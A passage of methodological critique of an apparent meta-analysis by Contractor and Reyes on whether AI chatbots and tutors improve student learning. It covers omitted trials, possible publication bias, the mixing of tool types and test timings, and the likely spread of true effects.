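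The pool leaves out some of the largest and most discussed trials. The Maryland trial by Liu and colleagues, which reported a loss of 0.29 SD, would fail the fourth rule because its main outcome was the course grade. The pool also omits two trials that seem to meet every rule, Barcaui's Brazilian trial (a loss of 0.68 SD on a surprise test) and the trial across 19 universities (a gain of 0.26 SD). Contractor and Reyes list their rules but not their databases or search terms, so they may have missed these trials, or the papers may have appeared too late. Adding both would lower the average only slightly, to roughly 0.16 SD.

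Publication bias could still affect the 14 studies, and Contractor and Reyes don't adjust for it. The five studies with at most 110 students have a simple average of 0.30 SD, while the four with more than 500 average 0.09 SD. Publication bias would produce a difference like this, but three of the four large studies took place in schools, so it could also reflect younger students or different subjects. The question matters more with random-effects weighting, which gives small studies more influence than the simpler 1 / SE² weights would.

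The average also mixes general chatbots with AI tutors, and tests taken immediately with tests taken weeks later. The Michigan construction trial, for example, found a large gain from set questions and almost none from free use, but the average includes it as one study with a single combined effect.

Contractor and Reyes give no prediction interval, but the width of their confidence interval and the sizes of the trials suggest that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.15 SD. The true effect in a new trial of this kind could therefore be anything from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 SD. A small gain is the best guess, but a university can't assume that its own assistant will produce one.
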